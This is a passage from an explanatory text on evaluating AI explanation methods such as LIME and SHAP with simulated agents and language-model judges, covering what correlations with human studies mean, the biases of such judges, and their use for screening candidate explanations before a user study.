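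The furniture result arises because the slope of the line that LIME fits to the model's outputs indicates whether a longer item would cost more or less, while SHAP compares the item with an average one. Suppose that the predicted price rises with length up to 150 centimetres and then falls. A 160-centimetre table may still cost more than average because of its length, so SHAP gives length a positive number, even though a longer table would cost less.

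The perfect score in forward simulation is less impressive. LIME gets its weights by fitting a linear model to the output that the agent has to predict, which probably made the agent's task easier.

An agent's failure and its success support different conclusions. If readers use only the material in front of them, then

*accuracy of any reader ≤ best accuracy that the material allows*

A well-trained agent gives an estimate of the right-hand side. If the agent stays near chance, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and there is little point in testing it on people. If the agent succeeds, the explanation contains the information, but people may fail to extract it. With LIME, the furniture agent was almost always right, while people's scores had a standard deviation of 28 points, twice as large as with SHAP. Some people had worked out how to use the numbers and others had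 not.

Wording can also mislead people without affecting the agent. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues gave participants a fuller definition of the importance scores, and many misread it as saying that a positive score for length meant a higher price for a longer item. The agent never read the instructions, so its accuracy could not have revealed this problem. Participants also struggled when items had three or more features.

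An agent's failure is evidence against an explanation only if the agent has learned as much as it can. For the data error task, one type of neural network reached 99.8% accuracy with SHAP values for 100 records. Another type, trained on the same amount of data, reached 57.9% and needed four and a half times as much data to catch up. A researcher who had tried only the second network might have discarded a useful explanation. Trying several kinds of agent and adding training data until accuracy levels off reduces this risk.

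The inequality also fails when people know things the agent doesn't. Chen and colleagues told participants to ignore what they knew about furniture prices, but a nurse can't do that with what she knows about a patient. Even an explanation that carries too little information on its own might remind her to check something.

An agent's accuracy is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a program that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong. An agent given these highlights would quickly learn that highlighted punctuation means a wrong answer, and it would score perfectly even though the highlights describe nothing in the model. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check faithfulness and stability separately.

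### A language model as the participant

A language model can follow a study's instructions without being trained on the task. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to predict another model's outputs from concept-based explanations. It presents the results as an approximation that can motivate studies with people but not replace them.

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of simulated users in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*. They had seven language models repeat a study of counterfactual and causal explanations, in which people judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether chemicals were safe. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but the results depended on which model was used and whether it could see its earlier answers. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues distinguish agreement about exact ratings from agreement about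 which explanation is better, which is all a developer choosing between explanations needs.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies. They had to replace some of the materials because the originals were lost or the models might have known the answers. The table shows the average rank correlation with the human results, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

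| Task | Result with people | Main changes for the models | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict blood alcohol | Counterfactuals best, then causal explanations, then none | Invented data with unnamed features | 0.71 |
| Predicting incomes with AI advice | Similar examples best, then no AI, then feature attributions | Reconstructed cases and explanations | 0.67 |
| Deciding whether to see a film | Similar viewers' ratings most persuasive | 6 of the 21 explanations, no real film title | 0.76 |
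| Improving a diabetes model | Combined information best, then facts about the data, then facts about the model | Prompts and a screenshot in place of an interactive tool | 0.57 |
| Responding to a refused loan | Less willing to make larger changes | A different loan dataset | 0.51 |

The average correlation over all five studies is 0.65. This is easy to overrate, because three of the studies rank only three conditions. With three conditions and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A random order matches the human order one time in six, and its correlation is positive half the time. Even a correlation of 0.5 can mean that the model ranked the wrong explanation first.

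The models beat chance on some tasks. In the blood alcohol study, eight of the 14 models reproduced the human ranking exactly, while random orders would have produced two or three matches. But these matches are weaker evidence than eight successes in 14 independent studies would be, because the models were trained on overlapping text and were all compared with the same human ranking. A single shared tendency could have produced most of the matches.

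The loan figure is instead the correlation between a model's stated willingness to follow a plan and how small the required changes are. A positive value means that models, like people, tend to be more willing to follow plans that require smaller changes. But 0.76 is not necessarily closer to human behavior than 0.4, because willingness and the size of the changes were only moderately correlated among people. Without this task, the average is 0.68.

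Results were less stable for the diabetes model. Twelve of the 14 models had a positive correlation, but only five had a 95% interval entirely above zero. Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet ranked the conditions exactly as people did in the blood alcohol and income studies, but their correlation here was −0.5, so a model that did well on one task could do poorly on another. Kenny and colleagues looked at the fourth of five attempts in 420 runs. Only 40 of these attempts set a new best accuracy, and 19 of those did so by one correct prediction out of 116. Differences this small can easily put three conditions in the wrong order.

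#### When a ranking survives

A model can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are far from people's. Let μ(A) and μ(B) be people's average results with explanations A and B, and let ε(A) and ε(B) be the amounts by which the language model's averages differ from them. Kenny and colleagues show that the order is safe if

*|ε(A) − ε(B)| < |μ(A) − μ(B)|*

Suppose people get 70% of questions right with explanation A and 65% with explanation B, while the model simulating them gets 90% and 87%. The model overestimates human accuracy by 20 points for A and 22 for B. These errors differ by only 2 points, less than the 5-point gap between the human scores, so A still scores higher. If the task is so easy for the model that it gets 98% with either explanation, the errors are 28 and 33 points. That 5-point difference cancels the human gap, and A and B tie.

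Something like this happened when the models had to guess people's professions from short biographies. They did so well unaided that the explanations could hardly help. Kenny and colleagues reasonably kept this task out of the main results, so the 0.65 doesn't reflect a known kind of failure.

The condition is hard to check in advance, because doing so requires the human averages that the simulation was supposed to replace. In the blood alcohol study, the three groups of people scored 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, so errors that differed by more than about two points could have changed the order. Human differences that small may also be partly due to chance. Across 26 pairs of conditions, Kenny and colleagues found that more models reproduced the human order when the human difference was larger (a correlation of 0.54). Simulation is therefore more promising for telling a good explanation from a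 useless one than for choosing between two good ones.

#### One model is not a crowd

Running a model 100 times does not produce 100 different people. The variation in a human study has two parts:

*variance of answers = average variance within each person + variance between people's averages*

Repeated runs of a single model mostly imitate the first part. They could give a reasonable average for the furniture task with LIME and still miss that some people understood the explanation well while others were confused. More runs don't fix this, because they make the model's ranking more precise without making it more like people's. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses recovered about 93% of the comparisons in a model's own full ranking, and 300 recovered about 97%.

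### A language model as the judge

Asking a language model to rate an explanation takes even less work, since the model doesn't have to use the explanation in a task. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. The explanations came from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and the counterfactual generator DiCE. They prompted the model to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user.

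To validate the model's ratings, the researchers recruited 48 people online to rate explanations for a single case, a prediction of whether a customer would leave a telephone company. Four text explanations were each rated on eight qualities, giving 32 pairs of average ratings. The correlation between people's ratings and the model's was 0.693.

Much of that correlation may come from differences between the qualities. If people found every explanation clear but not very revealing about the model, a judge that always gave 6 for clarity and 3 for transparency would correlate well with them without distinguishing one explanation from another. The correlations within each quality address this, but each uses only four explanations. The judge ranked the explanations in the same order as people did for simplicity and transparency, but for actionability, the quality closest to usefulness, the correlation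 was −0.894. The judge generally rated counterfactuals as the most actionable, so it may have given both of them the same high rating, while people preferred both SHAP explanations.

For SHAP and LIME, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the faithfulness ratings with a test that removes features in order of importance, and found a correlation of −0.127. The ratings had a correlation of 0.749 with rank stability, which measures whether the order of the features stays the same when the input changes slightly.

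The judge cannot have assessed stability, because it rated one explanation at a time and was never given explanations of slightly altered inputs. It also had no access to the model being explained, like the evaluator in T-FIX. But its prompt named the explanation method. The judge rated SHAP 2.23 points higher than LIME for faithfulness, and the choice among the five methods accounted for about 87% of the variation in these ratings. SHAP was also generally more stable than LIME, and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the correlation.

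The methods' reputations could explain the entire correlation. Suppose a judge read only the method's name and gave every SHAP explanation a 6 and every LIME explanation a 4. With equal numbers of each, its ratings would have a rank correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87, with any measure on which every SHAP explanation scores above every LIME explanation. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.749. The ratings are not necessarily wrong, since SHAP may deserve its reputation and the removal test has its own faults. But a rating based on reputation contains no information about whether a particular explanation is faithful. Computing the correlation among SHAP explanations alone would help show whether the judge relies on reputation, as would swapping the methods' names in the prompt.

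The simulated roles need testing too. Simplicity ratings were 1.84 points higher when the judge answered as a developer than as an end user. The end user's prompt described someone with no technical background who wanted a simple explanation, so the difference may reflect the prompt more than real users. The comparison with people averaged over the roles, so it could not show whether real developers and end users differ in this way.

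The ratings also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall interpretability correlated at 0.67 with Claude Opus 4.7's but at only 0.18 with Mistral Small 4's. The correlation between Claude's and Mistral's ratings was about zero.

#### Agreement for the wrong reasons

People and language models can also agree because they share a bias. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations tended to get higher ratings from both people (correlation 0.46) and language models (0.51). If both favor length itself, a developer could raise both sets of ratings by adding words. The human raters disagreed with each other much more than the language models did, so a panel of models would understate how much real users disagree.

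A model can also agree with people often just because people pass nearly every explanation. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) asked 12 people with a background in software engineering to pass or fail explanations of program bugs, and compared their verdicts with those of three language models. On whether an explanation suggested usable next steps, the models agreed with individual people 87.5% of the time on average. But people passed the explanations 90.3% of the time, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed more often. One of the models, Grok-4.1-fast, did pass everything, and it agreed with people 90.3% of the time.

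A better reason to take such scores seriously is that higher scores were associated with more successful repairs. In one set of tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed bugs successfully 89% of the time with the highest-scoring quarter of explanations, 34% with the lowest-scoring quarter, and 50% with no explanation. However, some bugs may be easier both to explain and to repair, which would produce the same pattern. The repairs also came from a model, so they do not show that the explanations would help a programmer.

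#### Asking a question the judge can answer

A judge does better when its prompt contains the information needed for the answer. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of refused requests, such as applications for public housing. One family had too much money and owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. A language model's explanation mentioned only the money. That reason was true, but if the family spent the money and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home. The same problem arises with the alarm that either of two abnormal readings can trigger.

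Because the rules are explicit, a program can compute whether changing the facts in an explanation could reverse the decision. If the refusal has several independent reasons, the explanation must include at least one changeable fact from each. Language models that judged whether the stated reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation. When Arunkumar V instead asked a strong model whether acting on the explanation would reverse the decision, the model's answers tracked the computed ones.

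The outcome question is more useful to an applicant, and a judge can use the rules to answer it. A judge has no such rules for deciding whether a list of SHAP values is faithful to a neural network. But the outcome question still leaves out part of what a person needs, because an explanation can name the right facts without making clear what to do about them.

### Screening and piloting

Simulation can reduce the number of explanations that researchers have to test on people. Suppose a team has 12 candidates, of which three would help users, and a simulation keeps 80% of the helpful ones and 30% of the others. On average, about five candidates remain, and nearly half of them are helpful, compared with a quarter at the start. At 50 participants per candidate, the user study needs about 255 people instead of 600. But the simulation will discard at least one of the three helpful explanations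 about half the time. Including a few rejected candidates in the user study would show how often this happens.

Simulation can also help researchers design a user study. The SimEvals agent could not reliably find the data error from ten records, even with SHAP, but it succeeded with 100 or more. Chen and colleagues therefore showed participants plots of 1,000 records. Without the simulation, they might have given people too few records to find the error and blamed the explanation for the failure.

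For language models, Kenny and colleagues recommend including a condition without an explanation, which would show whether the models can solve the task unaided. They also recommend comparing several families of models where possible. They suggest averaging over different wordings of the prompt, although in one check GPT-5 mini's most common answer stayed the same in 148 of 150 cases after small edits to the prompts.

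Memorised data are harder to rule out. Many user studies use public datasets, and a model that has seen the answers does not need the explanation. If memorisation raises accuracy equally in every condition, the ranking of the conditions can stay the same, provided accuracy still has room to improve. A model might also remember the published result of the study it is repeating. Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o what ratings the film explanations had received, and its answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.21). That is mildly reassuring, but it covers one model and one study, and a published result can influence a model even if the model does not reproduce it when asked.

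Researchers would most like to simulate specialists, because they are scarce and busy. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest using language models for early feedback before asking clinicians, but there is little evidence that this works. Of the five studies that Kenny and colleagues adapted, only the one on improving a diabetes model had professional participants, and it was among the hardest to reproduce. A language model may contain a great deal of medical knowledge, but it processes every line of the prompt, so it could favour an explanation that busy clinicians, like those who used TREWS, would have no time to explore.
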